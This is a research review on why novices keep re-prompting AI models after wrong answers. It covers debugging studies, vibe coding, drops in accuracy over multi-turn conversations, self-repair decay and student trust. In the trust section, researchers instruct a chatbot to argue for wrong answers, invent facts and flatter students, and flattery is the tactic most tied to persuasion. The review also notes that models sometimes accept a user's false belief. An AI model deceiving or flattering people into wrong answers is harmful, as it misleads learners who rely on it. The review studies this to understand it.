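Some symptoms do show where the fault is. A compilation error points to the code, and many students who saw 15.4401 instead of 15.44 in the grocery problem worked out that they had to mention rounding. The list of causes is also incomplete. One student in the eye-tracking study replaced a faulty program with a correct one from ChatGPT but forgot to recompile, so the old version kept running. The student asked ChatGPT again, got the same code, compared the two programs carefully and found no difference. Rewording the request could not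 have helped, because neither the request nor the new code was at fault.

The claim that novices reword their prompts because they lack the skill to find the fault needs its own evidence, since a professional who has that skill may also reword a prompt to save time. If missing skill is the main cause, people who can read code should respond to failures differently from people who can't, even when both have the same tools. Some studies of people who build apps with AI, discussed below, allow this comparison.

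### Whether the model can do the diagnosis

Perhaps the user doesn't need to diagnose anything. A student who pastes in a failed test gives the model much of what it needs to find a bug, and some students already do this. Coding agents spare the user even the pasting. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) describes them as able to open, change and test whole codebases step by step.

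*ChatGPT: Friend or Foe* (Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where this kind of help worked. In early 2025, the researchers asked ten advanced students, who averaged about two and a half years of industry experience, to complete the registration feature of an unfamiliar 35,000-line web application. Three of the five who could use ChatGPT with GPT-4o finished, compared with one of the five who had only web search. One of those three pasted in a database error, and ChatGPT replied that the email address was already in the database. The participant, who had eight years of industry experience, didn't believe this at first, but added logging statements and confirmed it.

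A beginner in the eye-tracking study tried much the same thing with less success. The student had misread the task and written a program that counted even and odd numbers instead of positive and negative ones. After several wrong outputs, the student pasted the code and test cases into ChatGPT and asked why it didn't work. ChatGPT answered that some variables had no starting value. This was a real fault, but fixing it could not correct the misreading. The student fixed one variable, said the program now worked, and submitted it. When it failed again, the student blamed spacing. The student found the mistake only after going back to the task description, and then wrote a correct program within three minutes.

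ChatGPT apparently received the code and the test cases but not the task description. A current model would probably detect the mismatch given all three, and several classmates who pasted in the description got a usable program. But this student had read the description five times and thought the problem was in the code. Someone who doesn't realize they have misread a task has no particular reason to show the description to the model.

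Describing the symptom precisely can help the AI find the fault even after it has given wrong answers. Another student's program gave wrong totals because its counters had no starting value. Asked for hints only, ChatGPT pointed to the wrong lines, then recommended an approach the student had already abandoned, and then said the updated code looked correct. It identified the real fault after the student wrote that the program was still not counting negative inputs. The student could describe what the program was doing wrong without understanding the code.

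Supplying more material doesn't always help, though. One participant in Anderson and colleagues' study was unsure how to link two functions and gave ChatGPT a snippet of the code. ChatGPT misidentified which part of the application the code came from and recommended calling it directly. The participant did so, considered the subtask finished and moved on. When an error appeared later in testing, the participant showed ChatGPT a snippet, asked whether it contained an error, and supplied the error message. ChatGPT answered each question, but the participant stayed stuck for about an hour and never completed the task.

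These prompts included code and an error message rather than just rewording the question, but they evidently lacked whatever was needed to correct the original mistake about where the snippet belonged. Anderson and colleagues attribute the hour partly to the participant's flawed understanding, which shaped every question. An agent with access to the whole codebase could have looked up how the parts fitted together, so this case may reflect the limits of chat windows more than those of models. Four of the five participants without ChatGPT also got stuck.

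In another session, the participant misread ChatGPT's advice and changed the wrong function. ChatGPT repeated the correct advice until the participant understood it, but models sometimes accept a user's false belief instead.

The objection therefore holds for many faults in code, and it gets stronger as tools gain access to whole projects and their tests. It is weakest when the user has misunderstood the task, because the user then incorrectly describes what the program should do. The model can correct that only if it also has the original task description, and outside a course there may not be a written one.

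### What students did after a failed answer

In the Auckland course in late 2025, the platform had a code editor next to the chat, so students could edit the code or use the chat, a choice the earlier Codex and Auckland tools did not offer. Pădurean and colleagues analysed 2,636 sessions by 917 students, where a session is one student's work on one task. The platform ran each generated program against hidden tests. If the program failed, the student saw it unchanged, with what the researchers call a natural bug. If it passed, GPT-4o-mini wrote up to five broken versions, and the platform showed the first one that compiled and failed a test. Students saw the correct program only when no broken version met both conditions.

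The planted bugs were small. One made the program count each negative number twice, and another made it sort a list in the wrong direction. The instructions warned students that the model was likely to make mistakes and told them to read the code and edit it where necessary, but the interface never showed which kind of bug the code had. The table shows what students did when the first answer in a session failed. It omits the few who took neither of the actions listed.

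| First failure | Re-prompted | Edited the code | Immediate success after re-prompting | Immediate success after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural bug | 51.7% | 45.4% | 43.3% | 63.3% |
| Planted bug | 31.5% | 67.6% | 87.7% | 92.2% |

Students chose their own action, and those who could see the fault were probably more likely to edit. Their higher success rate may reflect what they already knew. Many of the students who re-prompted might not have known which line to change, so the first row does not show that students should edit instead of re-prompting.

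The two success rates also measure different things. An edit counted as successful if the student reached working code before sending another prompt, however many runs it took. After a natural bug, students who edited ran their code 2.15 times on average, though the typical student ran it only once or twice. A re-prompt counted as successful only if the next answer was correct. Allowing a second re-prompt would have raised the success rate for re-prompting by an unknown amount.

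The rates also combine five tasks, from binary addition, where 51% of sessions ended in success, to counting negative numbers, where 99% did. If students re-prompted more on the hard tasks, re-prompting would look less effective than it was. The researchers don't claim that editing is better, but they propose an experiment that would turn editing on for some students and off for others, which would come much closer to showing whether it is.

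The study provides more evidence on whether students can tell one kind of failure from another. If they couldn't, they should have responded to natural and planted bugs in the same way, but overall they edited much more often after planted bugs, where the code was nearly right. The difference was clear only in the two easiest tasks. There was no significant difference in what students did when the task was sorting part of a list or filling a grid, and binary addition produced too few planted bugs to test. This pattern is consistent with students being able to diagnose easy programs but not hard ones. However, the harder tasks also had fewer sessions, so a modest difference could have gone undetected.

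The follow-up prompts were more informative than the argument from diagnosis would suggest. Two annotators classified 204 of them by main strategy. Of those that followed a first natural bug, 31% corrected the function's signature (its name, inputs and return type) and 28% extended the description of the task. Many students evidently thought the failure came from a gap in their request, and they were often right.

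Results were worse when the researchers counted every natural bug in a session, not only the first. Students re-prompted 60.6% of the time, and only 31.8% of those re-prompts led directly to correct code. Part of this decline is inevitable, because students who succeed early drop out of the later counts. Still, students relied more on prompting in the sessions where it was working less well.

### Finding errors outside programming

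Programming students can at least test their code. Talkington and Molzahn (2025), in *VArsity*, describe a subject without such tests, electric power systems, which they teach at Georgia Tech mainly to final-year undergraduates and first-year graduate students. In spring 2025 they gave a class of 30 a solution written by ChatGPT o1 and asked students to find, explain and correct its errors. The solution contained three. Eleven students found all of them, five found two, seven found one, and seven found none. Everyone knew that the solution was wrong, so the seven who found none had trouble locating the errors rather than recognizing that there were any.

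The main error is a good example of a fault that's hard to see. The problem concerned a circuit whose reactive power (power that flows back and forth without doing any work) varied between −36 and 60 units. Students had to choose an inductor and a switchable capacitor to minimize the reactive power left over in the worst case. ChatGPT chose values that cancel it completely at both ends of the range, which leaves up to 48 units in the middle. Cancelling it at −12 and 36 instead leaves at most 24 units. This keeps the power factor (the ratio of useful power to the total the source must supply) at 0.90 or higher, compared with a low of 0.72 under ChatGPT's design.

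Most of ChatGPT's arithmetic was correct. Its mistake was a plausible assumption at the start, which a student who checked only the calculations would have missed. One student solved the problem without looking at ChatGPT's answer, got the same wrong result, and didn't know how to proceed. Solving a problem independently is normally a good check, but it can't reveal a mistake that the student and the model both make.

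Correcting the solution was a separate difficulty, as some students who found the errors still did badly at correcting them. Half the class produced a design that was right apart from minor slips, and two students corrected nothing.

In autumn 2023, the same course had used a similar problem with a GPT-4 solution that contained nearly a dozen errors, many of them obvious. 21 of 28 students found all or nearly all of them, although 18 still couldn't give a fully correct solution. The classes and problems differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that as models improve, their remaining errors get harder for students to find. The errors also become rarer. OpenAI's o3, released at the end of the spring 2025 term, got both problems essentially right.

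Students' own accounts suggest that many judge an answer by how it looks. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students how they recognise false answers. Of 96 usable comments, 54% described a direct impression, most often that the answer seemed illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. Some of these comments mentioned too much detail or a lack of sources. The other 46% described checking the answer. About 70% of these checks used something outside the model, such as lecture slides, a textbook or the result of running the code. In the other 30%, the student went back to the same model to repeat the question, ask for a source or ask how confident it was.

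An orderly, mostly correct solution like the one from o1 would probably pass a check based on impressions. Students can report only the false answers they caught, so the survey can't measure how many they missed. Even a student who catches a false answer may stay stuck. One student described trying a suggestion that didn't work and then getting the first suggestion again.

### Building software without reading the code

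Some people now build whole applications by chatting with an AI model and never look at the code. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy named this "vibe coding" in a February 2025 post. He wrote that he pasted error messages into the model without comment, which usually worked, and that when it didn't, he asked for random changes until the bug went away. Karpathy could read and fix the code himself if necessary, as Geng, Mulla and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, but a beginner who works this way cannot.

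A user who pastes in one error message after another may still be making progress. A message that differs from the last one gives the model new information, and a program with many faults may produce many messages before it works. Pasting the same message again adds no information, but a user who can't read the messages may not notice that they are repeating.

*Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examines 20 videos on vibe coding, seven of which are live-streamed coding sessions with 254 prompts in about 16 hours. Some of the vibe coders never inspected the code, while others read and adapted it. All of them had to cope with the randomness of the model's output, which made debugging a matter of "rolling the dice". They differed in expertise, so the videos don't necessarily show what a novice would do.

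Geng and colleagues asked 19 students to build a budgeting app in an hour with Replit, a platform that writes and runs the code but doesn't display it by default. Nine came from an introductory programming course and ten from an advanced software engineering course. Of their 377 prompts, 61% asked for help with a bug, and only 12 asked for an explanation or clarification. Of the 1,830 recorded actions, about 7% involved code or logs, and only 13 were edits. The students spent most of their effort clicking through the app to see what worked.

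On average, 28.9% of the introductory students' prompts reported a bug with almost no useful detail, for example that the buttons appeared but didn't work, compared with 8.4% of the advanced students' prompts. Seven of the ten advanced students wrote prompts that referred to specific code or implementation details, but only one of the nine introductory students did. Both groups had the same tool and task, so this supports the idea that skill affects how people re-prompt. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being able to read code, because the advanced students also had more practice building and describing software.

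Advanced students got stuck too. Four students, two from each course, abandoned their first app and started over when they couldn't fix its bugs by prompting. Three of them started over mainly to give the model simpler requests.

The largest direct comparison, *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026), surveyed 162 people who vibe-code, divided equally among non-developers, novice developers and professionals. All three groups agreed that they usually re-prompt several times to get a usable result, and they held similar views about how often the code is flawed. But non-developers agreed more strongly than professionals that they re-prompt instead of debugging by hand, with novice developers not clearly different from either group. Non-developers were also more likely than both other groups to give up on debugging because they couldn't understand the AI's code. Their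 median answer on this was 4 on a five-point scale, compared with 3 for novice developers and 2 for professionals.

The differences were small to moderate, and the survey relied on self-reports. The group labels were also somewhat unstable. Of the 96 participants whose answers the researchers could match across about four weeks, a quarter had changed how they described their experience. Fawzy and colleagues acknowledge that re-prompting may simply be an efficient strategy.

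A further analysis controlled for how much and how long people had vibe-coded, and how much they coded without it. The group labels then no longer predicted who would re-prompt instead of debugging, but people who did more ordinary coding still did this less often. Experience remains relevant, because ordinary coding is much of what separates a professional from a non-developer. No single measure clearly predicted who would give up on code they couldn't understand.

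*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), an earlier review of practitioners' blogs, forums and reports, supplied the survey's themes. Quick success was the most common experience, at 64%. Repeated struggles with prompts accounted for 13%, with some projects needing dozens or even hundreds of rounds, and 11% involved code that broke down or a project the user abandoned. People who write publicly about vibe coding may be unusually enthusiastic, so the true rate of failure could be higher.

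Experienced developers also paste in errors and ask for a fix, but they have other options. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, analysed videos of such developers. One copied browser errors into the chat and asked for a fix. Another used the error messages to form a hypothesis about the cause, then checked it in the browser or the code. Huang and colleagues observed 13 professionals working with coding agents. The nine who used agents to write code in their own field reviewed every change. Three who were working outside their field didn't necessarily read the code, but they closely watched the agent's decisions and the program's output, and one used a debugger on code that didn't work properly. Not reading the code was less risky for them because they knew other ways to find a fault.

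A non-programmer can sometimes manage too. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes how a primary-school teacher built an app for managing school trips, tested it and corrected its bugs without expert help, although the tool made significant mistakes. This is a single success, and the teacher is one of the paper's authors. She was a skilled software user, had completed a course on Google's AI tools, and wrote a specification for the app first. She couldn't judge the code as a programmer would, but she knew how a school trip should work, so she was well placed to notice the app's errors.

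## How repeated prompting affects the model's answers

A chatbot computes each answer from the text of the whole conversation so far. When a student replies "that's still wrong", the model receives the original request, its own failed program and the complaint. The earlier attempts may show the model what to avoid or lead it to repeat the same mistake. The Codex website, by contrast, sent only the student's latest description, so the model received none of the earlier attempts.

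### Instructions split across a conversation

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when a model receives a task in pieces. They took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split each one into "shards" that together carry the same information. In one original, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he needs to get 60. In the split version, the first message is a question about how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The rate, the target and the melting follow in separate messages.

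A second model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one shard per message. The system scored each full answer the tested model gave. The conversation ended when an answer was correct or the shards ran out, so a model that answered early and got it wrong could try again. Each of fifteen models had ten such conversations per instruction, across six kinds of task: Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, school maths, captions for tables and summaries of documents.

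Splitting the instructions cut the models' scores by an average of 39% relative to the originals. GPT-4.1 fell from 97% to 73% on Python functions and from 93% to 46% on database queries. The rewording involved in splitting explains little of this drop, because models that received all the parts at once, as a bulleted list, kept 95% of their original score. In a smaller test with two models, scores dropped even when an instruction was split into only two parts.

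Laban and Hayashi trace the drop to several behaviors. Models tend to give a complete answer before they have all the details, filling the gaps with assumptions. They then base later answers on the earlier wrong ones. They also give too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. A model given only Jay's rate and his target would probably answer three hours. The correct answer is five, but by the time the user mentions the melting, the conversation already contains a worked solution without it. The drop occurs only when a task depends on all its parts. When the researchers had two models translate a document that arrived two sentences at a time, quality held up, since a model can translate most sentences without knowing what comes next.

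The results also varied widely from run to run. For each instruction, the researchers measured *aptitude*, the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and *unreliability*, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. They conclude that models can still do the tasks but no longer do them consistently. Unreliability was still about 30 points after the researchers removed nearly all randomness from both the model and the simulated user, because one different word early on can change everything after it.

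These two measures exaggerate the contrast. In four of the six tasks, an answer scores either 0 or 100, so an instruction that succeeds in eight of ten runs and one that succeeds in only two both get an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. Aptitude can therefore stay the same even when the success rate falls sharply. Still, the same details can lead to a right answer in one conversation and a wrong one in the next, which matters to anyone deciding whether to try again.

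The simulated users were more helpful than many stuck students because nearly every message added something from the original instruction. These conversations were not unproductive loops, so the drop shows that even an informative re-prompt can fail because of what came before it. A student who finally mentions the rounding in a fifth message and still gets a wrong total could reasonably but wrongly conclude that rounding wasn't the problem.

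### Whether the user's way of talking is to blame

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that the drop exists but explain it differently. The simulated user never objects to a wrong assumption and simply supplies the next detail, which a model may take as approval of its answer so far. In their view, guessing early is what training for helpfulness encourages, and the failure lies in working out what the user means. They write the chance of a response *R*, given the conversation *C*, as a sum over the user's possible intentions *I*:

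P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

The model's answers depend on its ability to infer the task from the conversation and its ability to do the task once it is clear. Liu and colleagues argue that only the ability to infer the task declines in a long exchange. They argue that neither larger models nor better training alone can fix this, because users leave out information that the model cannot recover.

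To test this, they placed another model, the Mediator, between the user and the assistant. It reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, which the assistant answers. The Mediator follows a short list of rules that another model extracted by comparing failed conversations with the full instructions for the same tasks. The rules came from five examples per kind of task, which the researchers left out of the test. Across four kinds of task, GPT-5.2 scored above 90% with full instructions, 48.5% with split instructions, and 72.6% when the Mediator rewrote the split instructions. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained about 20 points each from the rewriting.

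The Mediator's rewriting clearly helps, but its success counts against part of the theory, because by the last message the conversation already contains every detail of the full instruction. The test also can't separate misunderstood intentions from the effect of old answers, because the assistant receives a clean request instead of a conversation full of its own mistakes. Under one rule, the Mediator takes details only from the user's messages and ignores the AI's, which directly addresses the over-reliance that Laban and Hayashi describe. How the request is rewritten also matters, since a plain summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 54.7%.

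Training can also close much of the gap, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on school maths problems. The models first learned to wait or ask when details were missing. They then learned to give the same answers at the end of a split conversation as they already gave when they saw everything at once. This recovered between 75% and 100% of the lost performance on maths. The models evidently already had the ability to solve the problems, but performed worse in split conversations because they answered too early.

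### Results on newer models

The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and found a 33% drop, compared with 39% for the earlier ones. Results improved most on Python, where some models lost only 10% to 20%. However, GPT-5.2 lost more than half its Python score in Liu and colleagues' version of the test, which presented the pieces in a more logical order.

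Most recently, Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on 750 factual questions that require combining several facts, presented both in full and split up. Splitting the questions lowered scores by 17% on average when the models answered from memory and by 11.7% when a search system supplied documents. With the search system, unreliability rose by 47%. Luna scored highest on both the full and the split questions but still lost 5.4 points out of 100. Google's Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7, although its answers varied almost twice as much from run to run.

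These drops are much smaller than the original 39%, but that may be only because the questions have short factual answers. The strongest models available in December 2026 are newer than any of these tests.

### Repairing the same program again and again

Studies of self-repair examine a situation closer to that of a user who keeps pasting in error messages, except that a script takes the user's place. The script runs the model's code and, if a test fails, sends the model the error and asks for a correction.

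Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured how quickly such repairs stop working, using 18 models and the 164 exercises in HumanEval. The quantity that decays is the share of the remaining problems that each attempt solves. If 40 problems are still unsolved and the next attempt solves 10 of them, its effectiveness is 25%. They fitted this curve to each model's results:

E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt)

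Here *t* counts the attempts after the first answer, E₀ is the share of problems that the first answer solves, and λ sets how fast effectiveness declines. Effectiveness halves every ln 2 / λ attempts. For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ is 0.46, so effectiveness halves about every one and a half attempts. It has fallen by 60% after two attempts and 75% after three. Adnan and Kuhn report that most models lose 60% to 80% of their debugging capability within two or three attempts.

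The curve fits 13 of the 18 models very well, although each fit uses at most six points. It fits three poorly, including a version of GPT-4, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved all the exercises too quickly to show a decline that could be fitted. The starting point also makes the decline look steeper, because E₀ measures how often a model writes a correct program across all the exercises, while every later point measures how often it repairs a program that has just failed.

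Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, ran a similar test on seven newer models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, with up to four repairs after the first answer. Repair helped every model, by 5 to 17 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16 to 30 points on a second set of simple exercises. The first two repairs brought at least three quarters of the total gain. Adding up the seven models' counts on HumanEval shows how the success rate fell:

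| Repair | Programs still failing | Repaired | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 229 | 78 | 34% |
| Second | 151 | 21 | 14% |
| Third | 130 | 16 | 12% |
| Fourth | 114 | 4 | 4% |

Success also depended on the kind of error. The models fixed about 77% of the programs that failed on an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran and returned a wrong result. The grocery bill is an error of the second kind. Three models did better when prompted to work out the cause before correcting the code. Qwen3 32B, for example, gained 7.3 points from two repairs instead of 3.7, though its starting score also shifted a little between runs.

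A model can also get stuck returning the same answer. Arimbur set the models to choose the most likely next word every time. If a repair returns the code unchanged, the next request will contain the same code and error, so the model will almost certainly produce that code again. The Codex students who edited a prompt and got the same program back had a similar experience.

### Falling success without a worsening model

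Easy problems drop out first, so the later prompts deal with a harder set. This may partly explain why the model appears in these curves to get worse the longer it works on a problem.

Suppose a model faces 100 faulty programs. On each attempt it repairs an easy one with probability 0.6 and a hard one with probability 0.05, and there are 50 of each. These probabilities never change. On average, the results look like this:

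| Attempt | Easy ones left | Hard ones left | Repaired | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 32.5 | 32.5% |
| 2 | 20 | 47.5 | 14.4 | 21.3% |
| 3 | 8 | 45.1 | 7.1 | 13.3% |
| 4 | 3.2 | 42.9 | 4.1 | 8.8% |

The success rate falls by 59% over two further attempts and by 73% over three, close to the decline Adnan and Kuhn report. It falls even though the model is just as good at the fourth attempt as at the first.

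Something like this must explain part of the real decline. In Arimbur's test, each repair request contained only the task, the latest program and the latest error, so the history was no longer in the fourth request than in the first, yet success still fell. Several exercises were solved by none of the seven models, so some problems were much harder than others. Adnan, Xu and Kuhn (2025), in *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation*, also kept only the latest attempt in the input and found a similar decline. They suggest that stronger models fix what they can early on, leaving "fewer tractable problems" for later rounds.

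To tell selection from real degradation, researchers need to compare results on the same problems. They could take each problem still unsolved after two attempts and try it both in the old conversation and in a new one with the same information. In the example above, both would succeed 13.3% of the time. If the new conversations succeeded more often, the old ones must have been making the model's answers worse.

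Laban and Hayashi's figures allow a rough version of this comparison. In one variant of their test, a final message restated every detail if GPT-4o hadn't yet answered correctly. Across four kinds of task, GPT-4o succeeded in 59.1% of conversations without the restatement and 76.6% with it, so the restatement fixed about 43% of the conversations that would otherwise have failed. When GPT-4o received the same list of details in a new conversation, it failed only 9.1% of the time. Even if all of those failures fell on the tasks that had gone wrong in conversation, a new conversation would have solved at least 78% of those tasks. The tasks are the same in both cases, so the gap between 43% and 78% comes from the earlier messages, not from task difficulty.

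### What a fresh start recovers

Adnan and Kuhn tested fresh starts with nine of their models, clearing the history and sending only the original problem when a model's curve predicted a loss of 50% or 80%. They kept the total at six attempts. With fresh starts, Llama 3.1 8B solved 82.3% of the exercises, up from 72.6%, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 92.1%, up from 84.1%. Across the two restart points for each model, starting fresh solved more exercises in 16 of 18 comparisons and one fewer in each of the other two. The average gain was about four percentage points, though models that already solved nearly everything gained little.

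The fresh start also discarded the error message, which should have been useful. For the models that gained, the failed program must have hurt more than the error message helped, perhaps because the program kept them on an approach that couldn't work.

Arimbur found less benefit from starting over. The study tested four models two ways, with a first answer followed by four repairs and with five independent answers to the original problem. Llama 3.1 8B, which had gained most from fresh starts in the other study, did slightly better with independent answers (79.9% against 76.8% with repairs). Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout did better with repairs, and Qwen3 32B did equally well either way. The comparison is not quite fair, because the differences amount to a few exercises and the independent answers used a more random setting. Still, the results suggest that a model that makes good use of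 error messages gains less from discarding them, at least in the first few attempts.

When a conversation has gone wrong, Laban and Hayashi recommend starting a new one and putting all the requirements in a single message. Repeating every earlier detail in each new message of the old conversation helped less, raising GPT-4o's score only from 59.1% to 65.3%. They also suggest asking the model in the old conversation to consolidate everything the user has said, then pasting the result into the new one. This saves work, but the list may include the model's own assumptions, and plain summaries did poorly in Liu and colleagues' test, so it is worth checking the list before using it.

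These experiments don't show how much a novice would gain from a fresh start, because their clean prompt contained the complete task. S23, the student who never mentioned rounding, would have left it out of the new prompt too. A fresh start helps only if the person has already supplied the missing detail, but too late or in too many pieces, and a novice can't easily tell whether they have. The model might be able to help with that, and the later section on model behaviour discusses when it should propose a fresh start.

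The users in all these studies were simulated or absent, so the results show what the model contributes to a failed exchange but not how novices behave in one. Laban and Hayashi expect real conversations to go worse than their simulations, since a real user may never supply all the details. But real conversations could go better when the user notices a mistake. A student who knew that Jay's snowballs were melting might tell the model that three hours was wrong, which the simulated user never did.

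## Why trust survives repeated wrong answers

A user who sends a sixth prompt after five wrong answers seems to trust the model, but "trust" can mean three things. The user may believe the answer on the screen. They may reject it but expect the next one to be right. Or they may doubt both answers and continue because they can't think of anything better to do.

Students who see a failed test usually can't still believe the answer is right. The student who gave up on a Codex problem after 26 attempts saw failed tests every time and can hardly have thought the code was correct. Such students may keep prompting because they expect a later attempt to work or because they see no alternative, and these two reasons look the same in a log of prompts. A researcher could separate them by interrupting a stuck student to ask how likely the next prompt is to produce working code and whether the student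 would like a teaching assistant to look at the problem now. A student who answers 70% and declines the help expects the model to succeed. One who answers 10% and accepts had lacked an alternative, while one who answers 10% and still declines has some other reason for avoiding help.

Without tests, users can believe the AI's answer. The simplest sign that they do is that they adopt it as their own, which is what most experiments measure.

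### Following an assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked psychology undergraduates 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. The students then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the last, it always argued against the student's own answer. Only some students saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many adopted the chatbot's answer to the last question.

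| Student's view of the last question | Correct answers shown | Chatbot always right before | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Students who saw the correct answers learned to follow the bad chatbot less. Students who didn't see them followed it about as often as the good one (the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). Even with feedback, 61% of unsure students gave in to a chatbot that had been wrong all four times, although the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

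The percentages are probably higher than an ordinary chatbot would produce, because this one was meant to persuade. The effect of feedback is the more useful result. A programming student with tests gets this feedback after every answer, while a student who asks a chatbot to explain a concept usually gets none.

In students' first conversations, which were about questions they felt very sure of, the chatbot persuaded them 84% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and 57% when it was wrong. On the questions they were unsure about, true claims persuaded them no better than false ones. This is especially discouraging for novices, who are unsure about most of what they ask.

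Earlier successes only partly explain this trust. Students' reliance started high and fell only when they saw evidence of errors, although Jones and colleagues had predicted that students would be wary at first and come to trust a chatbot that proved itself. A visible record of right answers did increase reliance. Students who could see this record sided with the always-right chatbot in 80% of disagreements in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. But students without feedback followed an unproven chatbot nearly as often, perhaps because of their earlier experience with other chatbots.

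Students' stated views of the chatbot poorly predicted whether they followed it. Those without feedback estimated that the always-wrong chatbot made more errors than the always-right one, but followed it just as often. Those with feedback rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most still took its answer to the last question.

### Switching answers in real courses

In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) observed 182 students who used ChatGPT for quiz problems in maths, physics, chemistry, economics and public health in autumn 2023. They classified 315 conversations, one per student and problem, by whether ChatGPT was correct, whether it addressed the question, whether the student followed its advice, and whether the student's final answer was right. Their counts imply that students followed 62% of the answers that were correct and relevant, and 54% of those that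 were wrong. The difference is small, though another model assigned the labels, and 17 of the 30 students who followed a wrong answer somehow finished with a right one.

The same study is the best available record of reliance over successive exchanges. Zheng and colleagues conclude that bad patterns often persisted from one problem to the next, but the numbers are small. Three students followed correct advice but still reached a wrong answer twice in a row, and five went from one kind of failed reliance to another. Stopping was far more common, as 48% of the students used ChatGPT for only one problem. They may have been disappointed, preferred their human tutors, or not needed help. Because these sequences run across different problems, they show which students came back to ChatGPT but not which ones kept rewording a single request.

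In the trial reported in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), 318 university students were taught Python or game theory, and 212 of them could use GPT-4o while studying. One game theory student entered a correct answer, then replaced it with a wrong one from the model. Yi and colleagues present this as an illustration and don't report how often it happened.

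In game theory, students corrected the model's wrong answers most often on easy problems and much less often on medium and hard ones. On hard problems, they almost never found the correction on their own. On easy problems, most corrections matched a right answer that the model gave in a later reply. Asking again can therefore help a student who couldn't have found the error alone, at least when the problem is easy for the model. Students who used the model were also less worried about inaccurate answers than the control group, even though GPT-4o did much worse on the medium game theory problems than on the easy ones. Newer models did better on the same problems, so there is now less reason for this worry.

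In a small classroom study, *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students* (Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues, 2026), master's students took a multiple-choice test alone and then again with GPT-4o's answers and explanations in front of them. In a course on visual data analysis, their agreement with GPT-4o rose from 64% to 81%. Seven of the 11 students improved and two got worse. In a computer vision course, where the students had already outscored GPT-4o, none of the nine improved and two got worse. With so few students, the main statistical tests showed no reliable effect. The computer vision students described themselves as rather sceptical of the model, so general scepticism may not stop people from changing a right answer.

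### Fluent explanations and the feeling of understanding

A language model can produce a clear, confident argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Jones and colleagues tested how much the argument matters, using questions that students had already answered correctly and confidently. Some students had a conversation with the chatbot, while others saw only one line stating its answer, with no reason. The conversation changed the minds of 42% of students, compared with 17% for the single line. Fluent wording accounts for only part of that difference, because in conversation the chatbot could also invent facts, reply to objections and flatter. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. In a further experiment, students followed chatbots more often than human advisers (83% against 65%).

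Conversation also made people feel that they understood. In the first experiment, students' average confidence in their answer to the last question rose from 21% to 76% after they talked to the chatbot, typically for little more than a minute, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Someone who feels that they understand has little reason to look for an error. Prather and colleagues suspected similar overconfidence among participants in their eye-tracking study.

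A correct explanation can create the same feeling. In Zheng and colleagues' study, a student asked ChatGPT for the formula that relates heat to entropy, and it gave the right one, heat divided by temperature. The student then divided 100 by 20, apparently leaving the temperature in degrees Celsius, while a classmate with the same formula used 293 kelvin and got the problem right. Students who followed correct, relevant advice reached a wrong final answer in 66 conversations and a right one in 65. A student who blames ChatGPT for such a failure may ask for another formula even though the first was correct.

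### Whether stated uncertainty helps

If confident wording makes people believe wrong answers, wording that expresses doubt should make them more careful. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, including two that tested this idea. Kim and colleagues added phrases of uncertainty to a search engine's wrong medical answers, and Zhou and colleagues measured whether people accepted a model's trivia answer or looked it up.

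How researchers measure a warning's effect matters as much as how the warning is worded. A warning that makes people reject more answers, right and wrong alike, protects them from some errors but also makes them miss some correct answers. Researchers can conclude that a warning improves judgement only if people reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compares different ways of displaying advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. With the more detailed of two displays, people followed 77.4% of the correct advice, up from 67.8%, but overrode 35.4% of the wrong advice, down from 43.8%. The added detail made them follow the system more, whether it was right or wrong. The study varied the amount of detail, not the wording of doubt, but an experiment on hedging could fail in the same way.

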